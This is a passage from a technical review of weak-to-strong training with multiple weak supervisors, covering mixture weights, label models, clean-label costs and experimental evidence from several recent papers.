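The label is best when the newcomer gets a weight of zero, but the student does best when the newcomer gets a weight of one, which means dropping the more accurate supervisor entirely. The reverse can also happen, as it did in the typing-split panel.

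If negative weights are allowed, a supervisor whose errors correlate perfectly with another's can still be valuable. Suppose two supervisors both favour long essays, the second twice as strongly as the first. Doubling the first supervisor's score and subtracting the second's removes the bias, but this requires knowing that the second bias is twice the first.

### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

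Every entry of $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma_\parallel$ depends on the target. Without clean labels, one can still compare the supervisors and train any number of students. But these comparisons show each supervisor's error only relative to the panel's mean error, so, as noted earlier, they don't reveal the shared error.

The best weights depend on this missing piece. Suppose two supervisors score an essay 8 and 12. For these same two scores, equal weights are perfect if the essay deserves a 10, but the first supervisor should have a weight of 3/4 if it deserves a 9 and only 1/4 if it deserves an 11.

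To see what is missing for the student, compare two lists of weights, $w$ and $w'$, and write $s_w$ and $s_{w'}$ for the students they produce. The squared target cancels when one subtracts their errors, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[(s_w - f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s_{w'} - f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[s_w^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_{w'}^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_w - s_{w'})].$$

We can compute the first two terms on the right from unlabeled data. The last term depends on the target only through its average product with differences between students. With $m$ supervisors, $m-1$ such products are enough to compare every possible mixture.

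Li and Cai construct two worlds in which these products differ but all the observations are the same. Their example can be restated with essays that are long or short, with or without headings, and typed or handwritten, with all eight combinations equally common. Scores are points above or below average. Supervisor 1 adds two points if an essay is long, one if it has headings and one if it is typed, and subtracts the same amounts if it is short, lacks headings or is handwritten. Supervisor 2 scores headings the same way but reverses the signs for length and typing. The student has access to length and headings but not to whether the essay was typed.

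In the first world, the correct score is the average plus half a point if the essay is long or minus half a point if it is short, and plus one point if it is typed or minus one if it is handwritten. In the second world, both effects are reversed.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
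| Error of a student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for the student | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with the other world's weights | 3 | 3 |
| Student's error with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The supervisors' labels and the students' predictions are the same in both worlds, so any method without clean labels has to treat the worlds alike. Equal weights are the best compromise, with a penalty of 0.25 in each world. Without clean labels, we also can't tell whether training a student on supervisor 1 is worthwhile, since the student loses 1 in the first world and gains 3 in the second.

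If we assume realizability, we can determine the gain but not the best weights. If the correct score depended on length alone, the target would be in the student class and the gain would equal the misfit, which can be measured without clean labels. But the best weights would still be 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

The supervisors' accuracies don't determine the best weights either. Another of Li and Cai's examples has three independent features $u$, $v$ and $z$, each equal to +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 has access only to $u$, and supervisor 2 only to $v$. The target is $u + v + 2z$ in one case and $u + v - 2z$ in the other. The supervisors' best possible predictions are $u$ and $v$, and each has a squared error of 5 in both cases. The student's only feature is $u - v + 2z$. In the first case, its error is 4.83 if it learns from supervisor 1 and 7.5 if it learns from supervisor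 2. In the second case, these errors are swapped.

Here, someone who knows how the supervisors were trained can work out from their labels that the target contains $u + v$. Only the part involving $z$ remains unknown, but the student's feature includes $z$. If the students differed only in features available to at least one supervisor, the best weights could be found without clean labels. This is useful for simple regressions with known features, but language models have no such known equations linking their labels to the target.

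A limit on the unknown part from an outside source can also help. In the essay example, the gain from supervisor 1 lies between −1 and 3 if the part of the target that the student can't represent has a root mean square of at most one point. That range is too wide to show whether the gain is positive, but a limit below half a point would guarantee that it is.

### What label models assume

*Label models* try to infer supervisors' reliability from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, and Ratner and colleagues developed a version called data programming in 2016. Users write rough labelling rules, and a statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy while treating the true label as an unobserved variable (*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, 2017). Label models commonly assume conditional independence, which means that once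 the true label is fixed, one supervisor's mistakes carry no information about another's.

With three supervisors and yes-or-no labels, the calculation is short. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) describes it as the triplet method. Let $a_j$ be the share of items that supervisor $j$ gets right minus the share it gets wrong, and suppose this is the same for true yeses and true noes. Under conditional independence, supervisors $j$ and $k$ agree more often than they disagree by exactly $a_j a_k$. Three pairs give three equations, and

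$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}}.$$

Three supervisors that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree on 74% of items (first and second), 66% (first and third) and 62% (second and third). The products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which gives $a_1 = 0.8$ and the correct accuracy of 90% for the first supervisor.

With binary labels, supervisors that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time can agree with each other as often as supervisors that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two groups. *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019) removes this ambiguity by assuming that the supervisors are right more than half the time. *Integrated Weak Learning* (2022) shows that, more generally, different label models can produce the same distribution of weak labels when the supervisors' error patterns are unknown. Having some clean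 labels reduces this problem.

Shared errors do more damage. Suppose three supervisors are each right 70% of the time, but the first two always give the same answer. The products are 1, 0.16 and 0.16. From these, the formula estimates that the first two are always right and the third is right only 58% of the time, because it counts the agreement between the first two as evidence of accuracy.

Language models can fail in this way. On the natural language inference items described earlier, Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data and alignment procedures, and then obtains only a range of possible answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models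 the dependence between judges. Even with better estimates of raw errors, we can't tell which errors a student will copy.

Li and Cai state the assumption that a label model would need for choosing a student's supervisors. Write each label as $g_j = a_j f + \varepsilon_j$, where $a_j$ is now a scale factor. The remainder $\varepsilon_j$ must be orthogonal to the predictions of the students trained on all the *other* supervisors, so that

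$$\mathbb{E}[g_j s_k] = a_j\,\mathbb{E}[f s_k] \qquad (j \ne k).$$

We can compute the left side without clean labels. If there are at least three supervisors and none of the products on the right is zero, dividing one such equation by another cancels the unknown product and leaves the ratio of two scale factors. This gives us everything needed to compare mixtures except one common scale. Clean labels are needed only to determine that scale, which the supervisors' labels can't reveal because doubling the target and halving every $a_j$ leaves them unchanged.

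The usual conditions on raw errors don't imply this one. Two remainders can be orthogonal to each other and to the target but no longer be orthogonal after the student projects them onto its own features. Unlabeled data can't confirm the assumption either.

### The price in clean labels

Without such assumptions, the straightforward method is *stacking*. Stacking trains one student on each supervisor's labels, runs all the students on $n$ inputs with clean labels, and finds the weights summing to one that bring the combined prediction closest to those clean labels. With a linear learner, this is the same as choosing the mixture of weak labels to train on.

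The cost is that the estimated weights aren't quite the best ones. Li and Cai show that the resulting increase in the student's error, the *selection regret*, is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the clean labels. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The size of the student's representation doesn't enter. For nine supervisors and $\sigma^2 = 1$, 400 clean labels give a regret of about 0.02.

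Clean labels have to supply only eight numbers to find the best weights for nine supervisors, even though the supervisors' error matrix has 45 distinct entries. Disagreements between the supervisors already fix 36 combinations of those entries, and one more combination has no effect on the best weights.

The part of the target that the best mixture misses acts as extra noise. In the essay example with two worlds, the best student has an error of 2, and the regret is exactly $(\sigma^2 + 2)/n$. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, estimated weights have a lower expected error than equal weights with more than 12 clean labels.

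Regret is lower when the weights can't be negative and the best choice is close to a single supervisor. In one simulation with 512 supervisors, it was 7.11 times $\sigma^2/n$ when one supervisor was best and 511 times $\sigma^2/n$ when the best mixture used them all. Known training rules also reduce regret. With eight numbers to estimate, it fell from 8.65 to 2.16 times $\sigma^2/n$ when those rules supplied most of the information. Under the student-based label model, regret doesn't depend on the number of supervisors.

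Clean labels can also help decide whether to train a student on a supervisor's labels or use those labels directly. The choice depends on the sign of the gain, which takes more clean labels to determine when the supervisors are varied. Li and Cai measured how many clean labels it took to get the sign right for every supervisor at once, with a 10% chance of any mistake. When the parts of the labels that the student dropped were identical for all supervisors, the number stayed between 100 and 110 whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When those parts were independent, it rose from 175 with 2 supervisors to 749 with 256.

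These estimates assume that the clean labels cover the inputs that matter. If one type of essay makes up a thousandth of the population, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. If the supervisors differ mainly on essays of that type, the sample provides little evidence about which of them to trust.

A few clean labels can be used either to select the most accurate supervisors or to correct the outputs of all of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared these approaches on a panel of language-model judges and found that correcting the full panel was usually better. That result concerns the judges' own verdicts, but when training a student there is another reason not to drop supervisors for low accuracy, because the student may filter out the errors that make them look bad.

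### When clean labels alone are enough

Anyone with clean labels could also train the student on them directly, without the weak supervisors. The table compares the two approaches for nine supervisors and a student with 50 features. It uses Li and Cai's formulas for Gaussian features and the values from one of their simulations. In that simulation, the target lies in the class and has a mean square of 5, the noise variance is 1, and the best mixture of supervisors leaves an error of 0.1.

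| Clean labels | Student's error: weak supervisors, weighted with clean labels | Student's error: clean labels alone, least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.52 | 3.58 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With few clean labels, estimating eight numbers is much easier than estimating 50. But the weighted supervisors can never do better than 0.1, while training on clean labels keeps improving as labels are added and does better than the weighted supervisors from about 470 labels.

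Least squares is a weak baseline, though. If most of the target lies along a few of the student's features, well-tuned ridge regression needs far fewer labels than least squares. In Li and Cai's simulation of that case, ridge regression began to outperform the weighted supervisors at a few dozen clean labels. Weak supervisors are therefore worth using when clean labels are scarce relative to the number of features the target mainly depends on, and when some mixture of the supervisors comes close to the target.

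We can't know in advance whether either condition holds, because the error of the best mixture depends on the target. A practical check is to set some clean labels aside and test both students on them. A third option, which Li and Cai don't analyse, is to start from the weighted student and use the clean labels to correct its remaining errors. This student's error could then fall below that of the best mixture.

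## Experiments with several weak supervisors

The main evidence on training real networks with several weak supervisors comes from five experiments. Three date from 2024 and used small or old models. Sang, Wang and colleagues combined versions of GPT-2 (*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, 2024). Liu and Alahi used image classifiers built on AlexNet, a network from 2012. Cui, Zhang and colleagues used five language models with about a billion parameters each (*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, 2024). More recently, Agrawal and colleagues boosted small Qwen2.5 models, and Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi included a baseline with two supervisors (*Trust Functions*, 2026).

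| | Supervisors | Why they differ | How their labels are combined | What the reported gain is measured from | Accuracy of combined labels known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues | 17 GPT-2 Small, 7 GPT-2 Medium, or 13 layers of GPT-2 Medium | Random resamples of the training data, or different layers | Vote or mean probability | Student of one supervisor | Yes |
| Liu and Alahi | 2 to 8 AlexNet classifiers | Each covers different classes or image styles | Student picks one supervisor per image | Student of one generalist, in PGR | Yes |
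| Cui and colleagues | 3 or 5 language models | Different model families | Pooled labels, a label model or a Bayesian loss | Each supervisor in turn, averaged, in PGR | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Up to 5 versions of one Qwen2.5 model | Later ones train on earlier ones' mistakes | Weighted mean of probabilities | Student of one supervisor | Yes |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | 2 language models | Independent models | Keep only labels on which both agree | Student before training | No |

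None of these experiments varied the supervisors' diversity while holding their accuracy fixed. Without knowing the accuracy of the combined labels, we can't tell whether a better student results from better labels or better filtering.

### How much of the labels' improvement reaches the student

Sang and colleagues asked their models whether proposed answers to science exam questions were correct. They bagged the supervisors, training each on 10,000 resampled examples. For another panel, they built 13 classifiers on different hidden layers of GPT-2 Medium. In separate experiments, they tested debate and human–AI interaction as ways to help a weak supervisor. The table gives accuracy in percent.

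| Supervisors | Labels | Student: GPT-2 Medium | Student: GPT-2 Large | Student: GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 Small | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 bagged GPT-2 Small | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| One GPT-2 Medium | 69.4 | – | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 bagged GPT-2 Medium | 71.4 | – | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| 13 layers of GPT-2 Medium | 71.9 | – | 72.1 | 73.1 |

Bagging GPT-2 Small improved the labels by 2.8 points, but it improved two of the students by only 1.9 and 1.2 points and the largest not at all. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between supervisor and student had become too wide. GPT-2 XL may also have been avoiding the errors that bagging removed even before bagging, since it was 2.1 points more accurate than its single supervisor. After bagging, all three students were slightly less accurate than the combined labels, so using those labels directly would have worked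 at least as well as training a student on them.

The two GPT-2 Medium panels are the closest these experiments come to a comparison at fixed label accuracy. The layer panel's labels were half a point more accurate, but its students were 0.6 and 0.7 points less accurate. Sang and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity among the bagged models, but they did not measure diversity. One would also expect this result if combining layers mostly removed errors that the student would have filtered out anyway. The difference may be noise, because with 2,000 test items each accuracy has a standard error of about one point.

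Boosting, which trains each new model mainly on its predecessors' mistakes, did little to improve GPT-2 as a supervisor. With one common version of the method, the later models added variety but were much less accurate, with the first three scoring 68.5%, 63.8% and 52.0%. The combined labels were 0.1 points more accurate than the single supervisor's, but all three students did slightly worse.

Agrawal and colleagues had more success with boosting. They treated every token of an answer as a separate training example and gave expert $t$ the weight

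$$\alpha_t = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t} - \ln\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the expert's weighted error on clean training labels and $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the error of the same model before fine-tuning. An expert therefore counts only to the extent that it beats the original model. The experts were versions of Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. These are their results on three multiple-choice datasets, with each pair of figures giving the result for one expert and then for the ensemble:

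| | ARC (science) | QuaRTz (qualitative reasoning) | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the supervisor | 54.0 → 57.0 | 81.3 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 64.0 |
| Accuracy of the student | 56.7 → 58.7 | 85.0 → 88.1 | 62.9 → 65.0 |
| Student's gain over that supervisor | 2.7 → 1.7 | 3.7 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| PGR from that supervisor | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.49 → 0.81 | 0.28 → 0.53 |

The students improved by 2.0 to 3.2 points, 65% to 93% as much as their supervisors, so their gain over the supervisor fell on all three datasets. The theory predicts this when averaging removes errors that the student would have dropped anyway. PGR still rose because the gap left to close shrank faster than the gain. When the test questions were harder than those used to train the experts, the gain over the supervisor fell on ARC but rose from 2.3 to 3.7 points on QuaRTz.

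The students also trained on the experts' clean labels, so these gains are not due to filtering alone. A student trained only on those clean labels scored 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9%. Adding one expert's labels raised these scores by at most 1.5 points, while adding the ensemble's raised them by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

The weights also mattered. When Agrawal and colleagues weighted five experts equally, the combination did worse than the single expert on all three datasets, and the result on QuaRTz fell from 81.3% to 76.0%. They needed clean labels to estimate useful weights, but the experts' training data already included them.

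### Students that improve when their labels do not

A student can improve without more accurate labels. Agrawal and colleagues also ran their method on QuaRTz with Pythia, a family of older models in many sizes, and reported how accurate the weak labels were on the student's training questions. In six of their pairings, the supervisor had at least 410 million parameters and performed better than chance.

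On average across these six, boosting changed label accuracy by 0.1 points but improved the students by 1.8. When the supervisors trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones, their labels became 1.2 points less accurate, but the students still improved by 0.7.

One explanation consistent with the theory is that boosting replaced errors that the student copies with errors that it drops. But these accuracies only measure which option a supervisor preferred. The share of answer tokens that the supervisors got right on test questions also rose by about one point, so the training signal may have improved in a way that the option scores don't measure. Training a student on each expert separately would help distinguish between these explanations.

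On yes-or-no science questions, Agrawal and colleagues found that boosting made the labels for hard questions more accurate, but the student did not improve in the smallest and largest pairs of models.

### Better than the average student or the best one?

Cui and colleagues trained a student on each supervisor alone and another on the whole panel. Their results therefore allow a comparison between the panel's student and the average single-supervisor student, which is what the theory of transmitted ambiguity is about.

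The supervisors were GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama, which judged proposed answers to science questions with 68.5% to 73.1% accuracy. The student was Qwen-7B, which reached 89.8% when trained on true labels. In the simplest method, the student trained on all the supervisors' labels at once. The researchers compared this with a label model and with a Bayesian loss that treats the labels as a small sample from a wider range of possible opinions. They ran each method with and without an extra loss that gradually gives more weight to the student's own predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

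| | Average single-supervisor student | Best single-supervisor student | Pooled labels | Bayesian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 supervisors | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| 5 supervisors | 80.9 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| 3 supervisors, with extra loss | 82.1 | 84.1 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| 5 supervisors, with extra loss | 82.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 86.6 |

Pooling beat the average single-supervisor student in all four rows, by 1.0 to 2.4 points, but beat the best single-supervisor student in only two. The label model stayed within a point of pooling in every row, so its reliability estimates added little.

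The best result, 86.6%, is 5.7 points above the average single-supervisor student without the extra loss. Pooling five supervisors accounts for 2.3 or 2.4 of those points, depending on whether the extra loss is added before or after pooling, and the rest comes from changes in training. With the extra loss, the Bayesian method scored 1.3 points higher than pooling. Both used the same supervisors' labels, so this difference reflects how the student used them. Without the extra loss, the Bayesian method did no better than pooling when there were five supervisors.

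Cui and colleagues report a PGR of 0.83 for this result, which they describe as 16% higher than that of the best single-supervisor student. The two PGRs use different baselines. The panel's PGR is an average over all five supervisors, while the single student's is measured from OPT-1.3B, one of the least accurate. In accuracy, the panel's student leads the best single-supervisor student by 2.3 points. Cui and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the combined labels, so it is unclear how much of the panel's PGR came from averaging the labels before training.

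Their results are also only a rough test of how the number of supervisors affects accuracy, because the two supervisors added to the original three were the most accurate of the five. Without the extra loss, pooled accuracy rose by 1.6 points from three supervisors to five, but the average accuracy of single-supervisor students also rose by 1.2 points. Most of the increase may therefore have come from better supervisors rather than more of them.

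A second task was to extract details such as dates and restaurant names from spoken requests, with Llama-2-7B as the student. Pooling again beat the average single-supervisor student in all four comparisons, and it beat the best single-supervisor student in two of them.

Here a supervisor's own score was a poor predictor of its students' scores. TinyLlama had the second-highest score of the five, 0.676, but its students scored 0.667 without the extra loss and 0.658 with it. BLOOM had the lowest score, 0.651, but its students scored 0.690 without the extra loss and 0.684 with it. The rank correlation between supervisors' and students' scores was 0.1 with or without the extra loss. On the science questions it was 1.0 without the loss and 0.5 with it. This is weak evidence because there were only five supervisors and the runs were noisy, but it fits Li and Cai's argument that a more accurate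 supervisor is not always more useful to a student.

TinyLlama also hurt the results of joint decoding, a method in which all the supervisors score a list of candidate answers and the student trains only on the winner. Adding BLOOM to the original three supervisors raised the student's score from 0.703 to 0.711, but adding TinyLlama as well lowered it to 0.671. When TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them, the student reached 0.706. The problem therefore seems to have been TinyLlama's judgement of other models' answers. Cui and colleagues instead blame its poor performance, but its own score on the task was above average.

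### Choosing between supervisors instead of averaging

Liu and Alahi let the student choose one supervisor for each image. Averaging the labels of specialised supervisors would mix one expert's label with the guesses of several non-experts. On ImageNet, they divided the 1,000 classes among two, four or eight specialists. Their student was a linear layer on top of DINOv2, a much stronger vision model. The student first trained on a generalist's labels. For each image, it then took the label of the specialist whose label was closest to its own prediction. It retrained on these labels and repeated the process with narrower specialists.

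If someone always picked the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists would raise label accuracy by over five points. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that gain. However, choosing the right one of eight specialists narrows 1,000 possible classes to 125. No supervisor provided this information, so part of the improvement in the labels came from the student's own knowledge.

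Liu and Alahi also discarded labels that conflicted too strongly with the student's predictions. This filter helped at every number of specialists they tried, so it has an effect of its own. The improvement of over 15% mentioned earlier is in PGR and required both eight specialists and the filter. On DomainNet, which contains sketches, paintings and other styles of image, six specialists and the filter raised PGR by 17% with plain class labels and 14% with probabilities. These experiments support using specialists when the student can tell which one to trust. They don't test averaging, because each image's label comes from only one supervisor.

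Uzunoğlu and colleagues used disagreement only to filter out questions. Their ensemble baseline kept the questions on which two weak models gave the same answer. This leaves no disagreement for averaging to remove, and any mistake that both models made remains in the labels. They compared training on these labels with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels, using general-knowledge questions from five benchmarks.

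The agreement filter improved accuracy by 0.2, 1.6 and 2.0 points for OLMo2 students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For Qwen3, it added 0.5 and 0.1 points for the two smallest students but lowered accuracy by about a point for each of the three larger ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points over all eight students. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not report how accurate the selected labels were, so the larger Qwen3 students may have done worse because the supervisors shared mistakes or because the filter removed informative hard questions.

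Their own method uses one supervisor and a small network, the trust function, that takes the supervisor's internal state as input and estimates whether its answer is correct. It beat the agreement filter for all eight students, by 2.2 points on average. They trained the trust function on about 100,000 labelled questions from another benchmark. With that many clean labels for a related task, learning when to trust one supervisor helped the students more than checking its answers against a second supervisor's.

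### Similarity between supervisor and student

The weak-to-strong experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measure how much one supervisor's mistakes resemble its student's, not how much several supervisors differ from each other.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues correct for this with *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

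$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own stated probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. CAPA is 0 for independent models, positive for models with similar mistakes, and at most 1.

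Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and give the same answer on 80%. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on 65.3%, so CAPA is 0.42. Two models that are each right on 95% and agree on 92% have a CAPA of only 0.17, because independent models would agree on 90.3%. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar each fine-tuned supervisor was to its student before the student's training. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Improvement is the student's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before training, not its gain over the supervisor.

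Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. If the supervisor is far more accurate than the untrained student, the two will give different answers and the student will also have a lot to learn. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. The 180 training runs shared seven models and 15 datasets, so their results are not independent.

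The direction agrees with Dong and colleagues' theory, in which a student drops more of its supervisor's noise when the two rely on different features. In Goel and colleagues' runs, the weakly trained students dropped many of their supervisors' errors, answering correctly 71.9% of the time on questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right.

The results say nothing about whether a second supervisor would help, because that depends on how the supervisors' errors differ from each other.

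Similarity can also bias supervisors that grade a student's answers instead of giving their own. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). Adding judges that resemble the student would not average out this bias.

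### Similarity among supervisors

Cui and colleagues' supervisors agreed on about 75% of science questions, which the paper describes as low enough for them to complement each other well. They look less varied after correcting for chance. Their average accuracy was 71.2%, so they would agree about 59% of the time if their errors were independent. Agreement of 75% implies an error correlation of about 0.39, which makes the five supervisors equivalent to about 1.95 independent ones. This is close to the two effective votes that Kohli found among nine much stronger judges.

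Goel and colleagues found that stronger models tend to be more alike. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Their preliminary tests suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

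Stronger models can have a higher CAPA and still share fewer mistakes in absolute terms. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 40% of yes-or-no questions with an error correlation of 0.2, and two stronger ones on 10% with a correlation of 0.5. The two weak models are both wrong on 20.8% of questions, and the two strong ones on 5.5%. But adding a second strong model removes a smaller fraction of the squared error than adding a second weak one. Averaging two predictions with equal error variances and no bias would lower the squared error by 40% at a correlation of 0.2, and by 25% at 0.5.

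The leaderboard comparison is observational, like the weak-to-strong one. Goel and colleagues note that proving that similarity is the cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. With supervisors, one could avoid this problem by training a large pool, using clean labels to assemble panels with equal individual accuracies but different error correlations, and having every panel label the same inputs. Training a student on each supervisor and on each panel would show how much of the panel's diversity reaches the student.

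### The predictions and the evidence

Most of the experiments involved fine-tuning whole networks with cross-entropy loss and measuring accuracy, while most of the predictions concern squared error and a fixed class of functions. Agreement between the two therefore suggests that the theory's mechanism carries over, but doesn't test its exact formulas.

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Missing |
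|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels and averaged labels produce the same student | None | None | A student trained each way on the same labels |
| The gain over the average supervisor is at least ambiguity plus misfit | Students of panels usually beat the average supervisor | None | Ambiguity, misfit and gain measured in one experiment |
| A panel's student beats the average single-supervisor student by the transmitted ambiguity | Cui and colleagues: pooling beat the average student in all eight comparisons on two tasks | None | The disagreement among single-supervisor students, which should predict the size of the gain |
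| Variety in errors that the student drops does not help it | Sang and colleagues: better labels from 13 layers, but worse students than with bagging | None | A measurement of which errors changed |
| Averaging cannot raise the highest available gain over the student's own labels | Sang and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues: the gain usually fell with an ensemble | Agrawal and colleagues: it rose on some harder questions | A comparison with the best single supervisor's gain |
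| The student's error falls as $1/m$ to a floor | Sang and colleagues: the *labels* stopped improving much after about ten models | None | Students trained on panels of many sizes, with members of equal accuracy |
| More inputs can replace more supervisors, except for noise in shared features | None | None | An experiment that varies both numbers |
| A student can improve the rate at which error falls, but not on an optimally tuned supervisor | None from panels | None | Panels of well and badly tuned supervisors, with varying amounts of clean data |
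| The gain can equal the sum of the misfits | None | Cui and colleagues: without the extra loss, the five students' separate gains sum to 48 points of accuracy, but the panel's student gained 12 | Misfits measured directly |
| The best weights for the label can be bad for the student | Cui and colleagues: supervisors' scores barely predicted students' scores on one of two tasks | None | Both sets of weights tried on real supervisors |
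| The joint bound holds for cross-entropy with geometric means and reverse KL | Xu and colleagues' students improved with geometric means of five supervisors | None | A check of the bound itself |
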